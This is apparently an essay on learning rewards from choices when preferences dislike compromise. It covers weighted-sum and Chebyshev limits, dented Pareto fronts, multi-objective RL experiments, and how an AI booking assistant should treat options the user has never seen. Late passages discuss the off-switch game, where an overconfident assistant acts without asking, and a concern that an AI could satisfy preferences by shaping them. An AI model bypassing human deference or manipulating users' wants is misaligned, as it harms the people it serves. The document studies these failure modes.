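A customer's answers can show that their preferences are not convex, even when the reward a developer learns from those answers doesn't reflect this at all. Suppose the booking site asks a customer ten times to choose between ten days by the sea and a split of five days by the sea and five in the mountains. It also asks ten times for a choice between ten days in the mountains and the same split. The customer rejects the split all 20 times. The developer then fits a reward that gives one fixed number of points for each day by the sea and another for each day in the mountains.

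### What a weighted sum does with good answers

This reward is a weighted sum, ax + by, and its indifference curves are straight lines. The split lies halfway between the two ten-day holidays, so its reward must lie halfway between theirs. If the sea holiday is worth d more than the split, the mountain holiday is worth d less. Under the logit choice rule, the probability of the customer's 20 answers is therefore

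σ(d)¹⁰ σ(−d)¹⁰.

Suppose a second customer takes the split all 20 times, and a third tosses a coin and takes it five times out of ten in each set. The formula gives all three records the same probability, whatever a and b are. The best fit for each is d = 0, which makes a day worth the same in both places. So even though the developer asked the right questions and the first two customers answered with perfect consistency, their fitted rewards are the same as that of the customer who chose at random.

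The fitted reward implies that the customer will take the split half the time, but this customer never takes it. A developer who compares the predictions with repeated answers to the same question will notice the difference.

### Concave functions, thresholds and Chebyshev functions

A concave reward has curved indifference lines and can score the split above the average of the two extremes, so it can fit the customer who always takes the split. It can never score the split below that average, so for the customer who always refuses the split, the best it can do is score all three holidays equally, as the weighted sum did. Many designers choose concave functions on purpose. *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on training with several objectives, notes that utilities applied to average outcomes are typically concave because they promote balance.

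Thresholds are another common choice. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) considers a rule that maximises one reward as long as another reaches a set minimum. A traveller might want as many days by the sea as possible, provided there are at least three in the mountains. If two holidays both meet the minimum, so does any mixture of them, and the mixture has at least as many sea days as the one with fewer, so this preference is convex and has no gap. Thresholds produce a gap only if meeting any one of several is enough. Someone who wants at least seven days in one place accepts seven by the sea or seven in the mountains but rejects three and a half of each.

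The Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) function can't represent a dislike of compromise, although researchers often recommend it for "non-convex" problems. It scores an option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, which is as good as possible on every objective, and a smaller shortfall is better. If the ideal is ten days in each place and both weights are ½, ten days by the sea fall short by 10 × ½ = 5 in the mountains, while five days in each fall short by only 5 × ½ = 2.5 in each place. Whatever the weights, the largest shortfall of a mixture is never more than that of the worse option in it. A smoothed version, which is easier to train with, has the same limit because it is concave, as Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) state in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*.

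A developer who finds a gap in people's preferences and switches to a Chebyshev reward therefore makes the problem worse, because the new reward can favour the split more strongly than the weighted sum did.

### Rewards that can hold a gap

One extra term is enough for the even split. The developer can subtract c points for each day of the shorter stay:

x + y − c·min(x, y).

If c is 0, this is the utility of the customer who only counts days, and if c is 1, it equals max(x, y). The formula therefore covers every depth from none to 100%. Spending z days in each place is as good as spending ten days by the sea when 2z − cz = 10. For the customer with utility x² + y², z is about 7.07, so c is about 0.59.

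The term will be right for even splits but may be wrong for others. This customer finds eight days by the sea and four in the mountains as good as 8.9 days by the sea, but the fitted formula puts them at 9.7. A booking site that relied on the formula would offer the mixed holiday to this customer, who would rather have nine days by the sea. The site would also have to ask about uneven splits and add more terms to correct this.

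At the extreme, the developer gives every option its own number. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's a matter of timescale* that if each situation has its own indicator, a weighted sum of the indicators can represent any reward function over situations. Such a model can represent a gap of any shape, but the developer learns nothing about other options from comparing one pair.

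A neural network falls between these two. It can represent nearly any shape, and it also scores options that nobody has compared. It may score them badly, as did the network in an earlier example that learned √x + √y and so overrated the split. A flexible reward model can therefore represent people's answers to questions about compromises, but we still have to ask those questions.

### The mirror image of Hotelling's problem

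The shape of the set of options can also cause problems when the reward is a weighted sum, because its indifference curves are straight lines. Suppose an AI system can follow one of three policies, which score (0, 10), (4, 4) and (10, 0) on two objectives. None of the three is worse than another on both objectives, so they form what researchers call a Pareto front.

With a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the policies score 10(1 − w), 4 and 10w. At least one of the extreme policies always scores 5 or more, so no weights select (4, 4). If the middle policy scored (6, 6) instead, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. An option is called supported if some weighted sum ranks it first, so (6, 6) is supported, unlike (4, 4).

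Hotelling's shopper had a straight budget line and a wavy indifference curve, and parts of the curve never touched the line. Here the indifference lines are straight and the edge of the menu has a dent, so no set of linear weights selects the options in the dent. Both cases are like holding a ruler against the rim of a dented plate, where the ruler touches the rim on both sides of the dent but never reaches the bottom. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) calls this limit classical and notes that it applies to any method that tries a range of linear weights. The depth of the dent stays hidden here too, since the weights would select the same two policies if the middle one scored (1, 1).

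A system that infers weights from people's choices goes wrong when someone picks (4, 4). If it requires the weights to be positive or zero, the best fit under the logit rule sets both to zero, which means the person chooses at random and has a one in three chance of picking (4, 4). This is the best fit even if the person has picked (4, 4) a hundred times. If the system allows negative weights, the inference is worse. With a weight of −1 on each objective, (4, 4) scores −8 and the extremes score −10, so the system infers that the person wants as little of both as possible.

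The person may care only about whichever objective is doing worse. The utility min(x, y) gives (4, 4) a score of 4 and each extreme a score of 0, and the preference it represents is convex. A Chebyshev reward with an ideal of (10, 10) explains the choice for any weight on the first objective from 0.375 to 0.625.

### Dents in the menu and gaps in the preference

The table shows what four people choose when the extremes are (0, 10) and (10, 0) and the middle option varies.

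| Utility | Middle is (4, 4) | Middle is (6, 6) | Middle is (8, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | An extreme | The middle | The middle |
| min(x, y) | The middle | The middle | The middle |
| x² + y² | An extreme | An extreme | The middle |
| max(x, y) | An extreme | An extreme | An extreme |

The person who maximizes min(x, y) has convex preferences, and a weighted sum fails this person only when the menu has a dent. The people who maximize x² + y² and max(x, y) have gaps, and a weighted sum can fail them even when the middle option is supported. For example, someone who maximizes x² + y² and is offered (6, 6) and two extremes will take (10, 0) if the other extreme is slightly worse than (0, 10), and will take (0, 10) if the other extreme is slightly worse than (10, 0). The first choice requires a weight of at least 0.6 on the first objective and the second requires a weight of at most 0.4,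 so no single weight fits both.

The two problems call for different remedies, but papers often treat them as one. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) criticises weighted sums for assuming that more of one value can always make up for less of another, citing as evidence that they miss options in the dents of the front. But those dents depend on what the system can achieve, so they don't show whether people accept such trades. The paper recommends hard limits and strict priorities for some cases. These suit a person who refuses to trade one value for another, but neither can represent a dislike of compromise.

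A gap and a dent are easy to confuse because a change of units can turn one into the other. Suppose the customer with utility x² + y² has a budget for ten days, and we measure each stay by the square of its length. Utility is then the sum of the two measurements. The extremes become (100, 0) and (0, 100), and the even split becomes (25, 25), far inside the line between them. The customer's choices haven't changed, but the indifference curves are now straight and the menu has the dent.

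If the developer measures each stay by how much the person enjoys it rather than by its length in days, a weighted sum may fit someone who hates splitting. But the developer has to learn the right units, and purchases at fixed prices can't reveal them, because x + y and x² + y² lead to the same purchases.

### Average outcomes and single outcomes

The menu of three leaves out the option of tossing a coin to choose between the two extreme policies. On average this scores (5, 5), which beats the (4, 4) policy on both objectives. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, note that such random mixtures beat every policy in a dent on average. Kubo and colleagues state that if random policies are allowed, the average outcomes form a polytope with no dents, as the occupancy measures did in an earlier section.

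Whether the coin toss is better depends on whether the person cares about the average or about what happens each time. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains systems on several rewards at once, distinguish two ways to score a policy. The scalarised expected return applies the utility function to the average outcome, while the expected scalarised return applies it to each outcome and then averages the results.

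| Utility | The policy (4, 4) | Coin toss, utility of the average outcome | Coin toss, average of the utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| min(x, y) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| x² + y² | 32 | 50 | 100 |

For a weighted sum, scoring each outcome separately and scoring the average outcome always give the same result. For the person with min(x, y), the coin toss is better than (4, 4) if only the average counts, but useless if each outcome counts separately. As with lotteries over holidays, the person with x² + y² doesn't mind the coin toss if each outcome counts separately. If only the average counts, the coin toss is a compromise, and this person finds it half as good as either extreme.

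In Mertens and colleagues' examples, a company that edits thousands of videos a day cares about its average speed and power consumption, while a patient goes through a treatment once and can't benefit from the average over other patients. Felten and colleagues conclude that policies in the dents matter mainly when each outcome counts, the user's utility is not linear, and the system should not choose at random. They add that most published algorithms assume either that utility is linear or that only averages count, so researchers have neglected cases like the patient's.

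Mertens and colleagues also describe a workplace where both matter at once. Employees share tasks that expose them to a toxic substance, and the harm to each follows an S-shaped curve. In the formula for a month's exposure, an employee who receives a dose D contributes

1 / (1 + e^(0.02(D − 400)))

to the total utility, which is close to 1 for a low dose and close to 0 for a high one. Mertens and colleagues expect that a good schedule will spread the long-run exposure evenly. With two employees and a total dose of 600, the formula agrees, since an even split scores 1.76 and giving everything to one person scores 1.02. But with a total of 1,000, the even split scores only 0.24 and the uneven one 1.00. The utility has no gap at low doses and a deep one at high doses, with the change at a total of 800.

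The employer could let the two employees take turns, so that each receives the full 1,000 every other month. This scores 1.00 if each month is judged separately, but 0.24 if judged by each employee's average dose of 500. Acute poisoning depends on the dose in a day, and chronic illness on the dose over years. Mertens and colleagues therefore argue that the employer has to apply a utility at several timescales at once, which existing methods do not do.

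Even with the right reward, a learning algorithm can miss the best policy. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives the example of a trader who flies cargo to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg, the trader can take a slow route that is always safe, a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that is instant and succeeds 85% of the time. The trader wants the shortest average journey that has at least an 88% chance of completing both legs. The best fixed plan is to go out by the direct route and come back by the slow one, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average.

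No set of weights selects this plan, because it lies in a dent. A threshold describes the trader's aim exactly, but an algorithm that applies it to one leg at a time still chooses the wrong plan. On the way back, it rejects the teleporter and picks the direct route, which is faster than the slow one and meets the 88% requirement by itself. The whole trip can then meet the requirement only if the trader takes the slow route out. The resulting plan also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units.

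Choosing at random between a plan that takes the slow route both ways and one that teleports out and returns slowly would do better on average than either earlier plan, with a success rate just over 90% and a mean time of 13.2. Vamplew and colleagues point out that some users would prefer the more consistent results of a fixed plan.

### Experiments on dented fronts

Several recent experiments test whether learning algorithms can find the options in a dent. In all of these experiments, the researchers set the weights in advance, so the results show what a system does when it is given a preference but not whether it could infer one.

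Deep Sea Treasure is a standard test in which a submarine searches a grid for treasure. More distant treasure is worth more, but each step carries a one-point penalty. The concave version has ten best trade-offs, and the front they form curves inward between its two ends. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained a learner with each of 11 weightings for 400,000 steps and averaged ten runs. They compared a weighted sum and a Chebyshev function with Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated outcomes for each action instead of a single score.

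| Method | Trade-offs found, out of 10 | Hypervolume, out of 801.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev function | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found only the two trade-offs at the ends, as theory predicts. The Chebyshev function could in principle have selected all ten, but it found three. Both learners also came across trade-offs during training and then lost them. Part of the reason may be that, as Vamplew and colleagues describe, these algorithms calculate a plan's value by adding rewards step by step, which is no longer valid once a non-linear function is applied to the total.

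Hypervolume, the usual measure of success, is the area of outcomes that the found solutions match or beat, measured from a fixed reference point. The weighted sum reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume while missing eight of the ten trade-offs, including every compromise. A developer who looked only at hypervolume would hardly notice the loss.

In a second test, Four-Room, a learner collects three kinds of object in a larger grid, and nobody knows the true front. The weighted sum did better there, with a hypervolume of 71 against 49 for the Chebyshev function. Shah and Jeewa could not run Pareto Q-learning on Four-Room because its table grows too large.

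The Chebyshev function also did badly when used to train a robot. In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) trained a ground robot to find objects, explore and stay out of an area where it might disturb wildlife. Over eight weightings and five runs, the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 0.199 and the plain Chebyshev function only 0.122. With the plain function, the robot learns only from whichever objective is furthest behind, and that objective can change abruptly from one update to the next. A heavily smoothed version behaved like the weighted sum, and a lightly smoothed one behaved like the plain function.

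Their method adjusts the smoothing during training and reached 0.291, but most of the gain seems to have come from other parts of the method. When they fixed the smoothing at a good value and changed nothing else, the result was 0.290. When they removed the step that stops one objective's update from undoing another's, the result fell to 0.187, below that of the weighted sum.

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also found that conflicting updates cause much of the damage. In their tests, adding the objectives together too early cancelled 60% to 65% of the learning signal. They kept a weighted sum but applied the weights later, and they report the best results so far on several standard robot-control tasks. They acknowledge that their method would find only the extremes of a front like Deep Sea Treasure's.

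Ambadkar and colleagues had first tried several non-linear functions, all of which made training unstable. They used proximal policy optimisation, a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can change the system. They argue that non-linear functions upset the calibration of this limit, and that researchers should look for the missing trade-offs by other means. Their argument may be too general, because Murillo-González and colleagues built on the same algorithm and trained successfully with a smoothed Chebyshev function on different tasks.

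Kubo and colleagues tested smoothed Chebyshev functions on fronts without dents. On a straight stretch of the front, the trade-off chosen by a weighted sum jumps from one end to the other as the weights change, like the choice of the holiday-maker with utility x + y. They prove that with the smoothed function, the chosen trade-off moves continuously and can reach every point on the front. On eight game-like tasks, their method had an average rank of 1.75 among six methods by hypervolume, compared with 4.25 for the weighted sum. By average utility, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, a difference within the margin of error.

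*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 19 problems about sharing out a city's resources, includes a harder case in which one objective gives no reward until production exceeds five units. Spreading resources thinly then earns nothing from that objective, so the preference, measured in units of production, is against compromise. The system, trained with a smoothed Chebyshev function, often spread resources too thinly to earn the reward. Jiang and colleagues attribute such errors partly to a network whose output changes smoothly with the weights on the objectives, even where the best allocation changes abruptly.

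### Weighted objectives in language models

Chatbot developers use weighted sums in much the same way. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the developer trains a separate reward model for each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and then trains the chatbot on a weighted sum of the rewards. Some systems let the user set the weights afterwards. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studies a single model that takes the user's weights as an input, so that one training run can serve everyone. In these systems the user states the weights directly instead of having them inferred from choices. A user who wants either a thorough answer or a short one, and dislikes those in between, can't express that preference by setting weights.

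Fixed weights miss part of a non-convex front, so *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) changes the weights during training. Across several data sets and model families, this gave better trade-offs than fixed weights in fewer training steps. But the weights depend on training progress, so they carry no information about what users prefer. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* uses thresholds instead. On artificial data with a known front, maximising one reward while keeping the other above a minimum came close to the front, which existing methods failed to reach.

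Because a chatbot's answers are partly random, mixtures can fill the dents, as they did for the three policies, but only in the average over many answers. A user who asks once and gets one extreme or the other does not benefit from the balanced average.

Other work does learn from users' choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a separate reward to each user's comparisons. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) takes a fixed list of objectives and infers one person's weights on them from that person's choices between pairs of responses. It then merges several expert models in proportion to the average estimated weights and uses the spread of the estimates to measure uncertainty.

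That measure could mislead a developer if the person dislikes compromise. Suppose a learner of this kind uses the logit rule with weights that add up to 1, and is given the 20 answers of the customer who always refused the split. It will estimate the weight on the sea at 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.045, which falls to about 0.022 after 80 such answers. More answers thus increase the learner's confidence that the customer values both places equally, and a system that weights a sea expert and a mountain expert equally will probably recommend the split.

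The reward in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* can better represent such a person's preferences. *The Missing Coefficients* describes the method as learning the components of the reward from many users and inferring only the weights for each new one. If some earlier users liked balanced responses and others disliked them, one of the components may measure balance, and a new user can then have a negative weight on it. With a fixed list of objectives, the developer would have to add balance by hand and score it separately from the strength of either side.

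## Decide how an AI system should act where no choice was observed

Suppose the booking site gives each customer an AI assistant that can bargain with hotels. One user has always taken either ten days by the sea, (10, 0), or ten in the mountains, (0, 10), whichever was slightly cheaper that year. The assistant can now get seven days in each place, (7, 7), for the same price. The user's past choices don't show what they would think of this holiday. The assistant can book it, stay with ten days in one place, or ask the user.

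### The case for ignoring the hidden region

Hotelling thought that only the parts of an indifference curve that purchases reveal "can be regarded as possessing any importance". This is correct for someone who only wants to predict purchases at fixed prices. Suppose an economist convexifies a person's preference by drawing a straight line between the two feet of every arch in the indifference curves. A mixture of the bundles at the two feet costs the average of what they cost, so it is never cheaper than the cheaper bundle. Treating the mixture as equally good therefore never gives the person a cheaper way to be equally well off, and the predicted purchases stay the same except at the exact price ratio where the purchase jumps. At that ratio, someone with the convexified preference would also accept the mixtures.

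The economist can calculate how much a price change hurts people. Suppose a day by the sea costs 100 and a day in the mountains 125, and the price by the sea rises to 110. The three holiday-makers with utilities x + y, x² + y² and max(x, y) each need 1,100 instead of 1,000 to be as well off as before. If the price by the sea rises to 150, each needs 1,250, the price of ten days in the mountains. A government can therefore compensate them for the rise without knowing how they feel about splitting a holiday between the two places.

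The convex substitute can also rank the bundles that people actually bought correctly, as in the earlier example by Polisson and Renou.

### Why an assistant needs to know about it

Hotelling's argument assumes that people choose for themselves from everything they can afford at fixed prices, so someone who dislikes compromises can always avoid them. That is no longer true when an assistant books a holiday or drafts a contract, because it chooses for the person or adds options that were never on a price list. Whether the person is better off then depends on how much they dislike compromises.

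Halevy and colleagues show that if Varian's method ranks a bundle below one a person bought, the person does not prefer that bundle to their purchase, whether or not their preferences are convex. But the method can rank a bundle above the purchase even when the person considers it worse. An assistant can therefore rely on the method to reject replacements for the user's choice, but not to recommend them.

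For example, their investor who likes large gains bought a portfolio that pays 0.124 or 2.222 with equal chances, and on another occasion preferred a different portfolio to it. The investor values the first portfolio as much as a certain payment of about 1.6. A mixture of the two portfolios pays about 1.46 for certain. If the investor's preferences were convex, this mixture would be at least as good as the first portfolio, and a certain 1.5 would be better still. An adviser who assumed convexity and exchanged the first portfolio for a certain 1.5 would make the investor worse off.

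The assistant could make the same mistake with (7, 7). Every past choice fits the utility x + y, which makes seven days in each place as good as fourteen by the sea.

The assistant could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that the user rejects all split holidays because none appear in the record. The user could have afforded (5, 5) and didn't want it, but could never have afforded (7, 7). In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied systems that are wrong about which options a person had. Some of these errors did no harm on average, but others led the system to infer the opposite of the truth. The assistant therefore needs a record of the options the user had as well as the ones they chose.

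### Three ways to value the offer

We can compare the two holidays by finding how many days by the sea would be as good as (7, 7). It is 14 days for a user with utility x + y, √98 or about 9.9 for one with x² + y², and 7 for one with max(x, y). The regret of a decision is how much worse it turns out than the best decision for that user.

| Utility | Value of (10, 0), in days by the sea | Value of (7, 7), in days by the sea | Regret from keeping (10, 0) | Regret from taking (7, 7) |
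|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 10 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| x² + y² | 10 | 9.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| max(x, y) | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

These three are only examples from the identified set, which contains all preferences that fit the record. They do include its extremes. By the same reasoning as for the three holiday-makers in the first section, (7, 7) is worth between seven and fourteen days by the sea.

An assistant that guards against the worst outcome keeps (10, 0), which is certain to be worth 10, while (7, 7) might be worth only 7. An assistant that minimises its largest possible regret takes (7, 7), because its regret could be at most 3 with (7, 7) but as much as 4 with (10, 0).

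Averaging over the three utilities gives a third answer, which depends on how likely each one is. If they are equally likely, (7, 7) is worth 10.3 on average, slightly more than 10. But all three fit the record equally well, so their probabilities have to come from other evidence, such as other customers' answers.

Researchers have built reward learning systems on each of these ideas. In 2009 Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier proposed minimising the largest regret when a system knows the rewards only partly, and choosing questions by how much they reduce that regret. In 2020 Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik combined the average result with the average over the worst cases, using a weight that the designer sets. If the worst cases are the worst third, an assistant of this kind takes (7, 7) only if the designer gives the plain average at least 91% of the weight.

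### The answer depends on the unit

All these recommendations assume that days by the sea are the right unit. But we could just as well ask how many days in each place would be as good as ten by the sea.

| Utility | Value of (10, 0), in days in each place | Value of (7, 7), in days in each place | Regret from keeping (10, 0) | Regret from taking (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
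| x² + y² | 7.07 | 7 | 0 | 0.07 |
| max(x, y) | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The recommendations are now reversed. The assistant that guards against the worst outcome takes (7, 7), because (10, 0) might be worth only 5. The one that minimises its largest regret keeps (10, 0), because that regret is 2, compared with 3 for taking (7, 7). An assistant that averages also switches to keeping (10, 0), which is now worth 7.36 on average, while (7, 7) is worth 7.

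No fact about the user makes one table more correct than the other. Each utility function only ranks holidays, so we have to choose a common unit before we can say whether a gain for a user with x + y is larger than a loss for a user with max(x, y). The holiday used as the unit has the same value in every row. If any preference in the identified set ranks the other holiday lower, a system that guards against the worst outcome will always favour the one used as the unit.

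Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues addressed a similar problem in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their robot treats a designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted, and assumes only that the function led to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. In their example, a designer gives rewards for crossing grass and dirt on the way to a target and never thinks of lava. When the robot later meets lava, the written reward is no evidence of whether to cross it. The robot therefore considers many possible rewards and picks the route with the best worst case across them, which goes around the lava.

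Adding a constant to one of the possible rewards does not change the behaviour it favours, but it can change which reward counts as the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to measure every reward from a common baseline. Most sensible baselines lead to the same cautious route in the lava example, but in the holiday example the system's choice depends on the baseline. Using the user's present holiday as the baseline builds in a preference for the status quo, so the designer should do this only deliberately.

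A partial compromise can be less sensitive to the unit used to measure regret. Suppose the assistant could also get nine days by the sea and three in the mountains, or (9, 3). To the three users, this is worth 12, 9.5 or 9 days by the sea. The largest regret is 2 measured in days by the sea and 1 measured in days in each place, in both cases lower than for either of the other holidays. Because (9, 3) includes nine days by the sea, anyone who likes longer holidays would also lose at most one day by the sea from trying it. An assistant that guards against the worst outcome would still never select (9, 3).

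### Asking first

If the assistant asks whether the user prefers (7, 7) or (10, 0), the answer settles the decision. The assistant only needs to know which holiday is better, so it doesn't need a common unit or the exact depth of the gap.

A unit is still useful for deciding whether the question is worth the interruption. If value is measured in days by the sea and the three cases are equally likely, an assistant that asks and gets a correct answer delivers 14, 10 or 10 days, an average of 11.3. The best it can do without asking is 10.3, so the question is worth about one day. If users answer wrongly 10% of the time, the question is worth about 0.8 days, and asking remains worthwhile until the error rate reaches about 44%.

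Asking helps because the assistant is uncertain, and researchers have used this to design systems that defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a person and a machine pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. In their later "off-switch game", a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is at least as good for the robot as either alternative. But if the person makes mistakes, a robot that is confident enough does better by acting alone.

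Ryan Carey pointed out in 2018 that this safeguard fails if the designer gives the robot a wrong model of what people might want. Convexity is one such model. An assistant that considers only convex preferences will be sure that (7, 7) is worth fourteen days by the sea, so it will calculate that asking has no value and book the holiday. The user whose utility is max(x, y) then loses three days. No rule for handling uncertainty can prevent this, because the assistant is already certain. A designer who wants the assistant to ask has to include non-convex preferences among the possibilities from the start.

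Asking also takes time, and an assistant that works alone for hours can't stop to ask about every unfamiliar option. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that a machine in an assistance game can plan around this. For example, a robot that doesn't know which pie someone wants can make the crust first and ask about the filling later. The booking assistant can likewise make refundable reservations for both holidays and let the user choose in the evening, but only if cancelling is cheap.

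### Staying with what the person chose

An assistant that always books ten days in one place will never give this user a worse holiday than they chose for themselves. Imitation learning, which trains a system to copy what people do without inferring why, leads to much the same policy.

Some methods look for improvements while staying close to past behaviour. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", proposed in 2016, ranks a person's usual actions by estimated value and picks at random from the best fraction, say the best tenth. Even if some actions do harm that the estimates miss, the expected harm is then at most ten times that of the usual behaviour. If the usual behaviour never includes (7, 7), however, a quantilizer will never choose it, whether it is a good compromise or a bad one.

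The harm from this policy is easy to miss because nobody sees the holidays that the user didn't get. If the user has the utility x + y and the offer returns every year, the user loses the equivalent of forty days by the sea over ten years of caution. The record also never becomes more informative, since every new booking is another ten days in one place. An assistant that treats these bookings as the user's choices may even become more confident that the user wants nothing else.

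Imitation also gives no guidance when the usual options disappear. Suppose the seaside hotel closes for half the summer, and the assistant has to choose between five days in each place and eight days in the mountains. The user whose utility is x + y would want the split, and the other two would want the eight days. Rolland and colleagues give a tax on financial trades as a similar case, because nobody can judge how it would affect investors from their past behaviour without knowing what those investors want from trading.

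Staying with past choices is sensible when a bad compromise could do serious or permanent harm and nobody is available to ask. It is hard to justify when the user can answer in a few seconds, as when planning a holiday. Planning cautiously over the identified set is useful in cases between these two, but the designer has to defend the choice of unit and make sure the set includes the preferences of people who dislike compromises.

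### Whether choices are the right evidence

So far, the only reason to look beyond the user's bookings has been that they are incomplete. Some philosophers and economists object more fundamentally that choices are poor evidence of what people want, even when many choices have been observed.

Amartya Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) uses the example of two prisoners whom the police question separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both keep silent because they follow a moral code. An observer who infers their preferences from their choices will conclude that each wants to stay silent, although each would prefer the shorter sentence. Similarly, someone may spend every holiday by the sea because the family expects it. Sen argued that economists had exaggerated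 how hard it is to learn about people by talking to them, and had underestimated how hard it is to interpret what they do.

In *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021), Johanna Thoma defends revealed preference against the related criticism that a choice reveals a preference only if we know what the person believed. For example, a customer may choose the sea only because they wrongly think the mountain huts are closed. Thoma accepts that economists need to consider beliefs, but only to describe the options as the person saw them, which in this case were the sea and a closed hut. On this view, economists can still treat a preference as a pattern in behaviour rather than a state of mind that causes it.

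Thoma's defence doesn't justify Hotelling's verdict. If a preference is a pattern of choices, the depth of a gap is part of how the person would choose from other menus, so it is as real as the rest of the pattern. Both Sen and a defender of revealed preference can therefore support asking the user about (7, 7). Sen would regard the answer as information from the person best placed to give it, and the defender of revealed preference could treat it as a choice, provided the assistant then books what the user picked.

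A user's words and choices can conflict. Suppose the user says they love variety but turns down (7, 7) every time the assistant offers it. One reason to trust the choices is that people tend to exaggerate when nothing depends on their answer. James Murphy and colleagues compared 28 studies in 2005 and found that people typically said they would pay about 1.35 times as much for something as they really paid. But the refusals may come from habit or a misunderstanding about the journey.

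Welfare, meaning how a person's life actually goes, can differ from both. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree but stayed painful. When asked which trial they would repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one. They seem to have chosen by how the end felt, although the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Someone who remembers the last evening of each holiday might choose between (7, 7) and (10, 0) in a similar way. An assistant could ask how each day went, but it would then have to decide whether the days or the memories matter more.

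### Reasons behind preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a complete and accurate ranking of options would not be enough. It calls the usual approach "preferentist" because that approach treats preferences as the basic facts about what people value. In its view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system has to understand the reasons to know how a preference extends to options the person has never seen.

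For example, two users with identical bookings may avoid split holidays for different reasons, one because the train journey between the sea and the mountains is long, and the other because they need more than a week in one place to relax. If a new railway cuts the journey to an hour, (7, 7) becomes attractive to the first user but not to the second. An assistant that knew the exact depth of both gaps under the old timetable would still be wrong about one of them, but it would be right about both if it had asked why they avoided split holidays.

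Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as restfulness and variety, then weighs these standards against each other as far as possible, and finally decides. The researchers doubt that choices alone reveal enough about the standards. Language models may help because they learn from text how people use words such as "restful", but the researchers think that language models alone would model people poorly.

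Sometimes a person weighs two options and finds neither better, yet doesn't find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. If the user is exactly indifferent between (7, 7) and (10, 0), one extra day by the sea should settle the choice. If the user still can't decide, the two holidays are hard to compare rather than equally good. If the assistant insists on an answer, the user may give one, and the assistant will then record a ranking the user doesn't hold. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representing such cases explicitly so that the system can bring the hard choice to the person's attention.

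A preferentist can answer part of this criticism. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) defends building machines to satisfy human preferences. He means preferences about entire futures, and he counts everything people do, including what they say, as evidence of those preferences. On this view, (7, 7) with an hour's journey and (7, 7) with a day's journey are different options, and the user's reasons are evidence about how the user would rank them.

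The drawback of this reply is that the more detail we use to describe the options, the less we can infer from past choices about a new one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that without limits on the utility function, one that values only the exact purchases a shopper made would fit those purchases perfectly. To predict anything, we have to decide which details matter, and the user's reasons are the best guide to that. So the booking assistant should sometimes ask why the user prefers one holiday, as well as which one they prefer.

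The larger disagreement is about the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected should agree on. They think learning a reward suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one of their values off against another. Booking a holiday may be such a task, but advising someone whether to emigrate is not.

Asking the user may also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interaction with AI systems, and that a system judged only by satisfied preferences could succeed by shaping what people want. An assistant that calls (7, 7) "the best of both" may get a different answer from one that mentions packing twice. If the user had no settled view beforehand, neither answer reveals a depth that existed before the question. The question is still useful because the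 user has to choose a holiday, but the assistant has reason to describe both options plainly and not to treat one answer as permanent.

### Instructions and new opportunities

Developers already have to take a position on some of these questions. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI also wants models to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't address.

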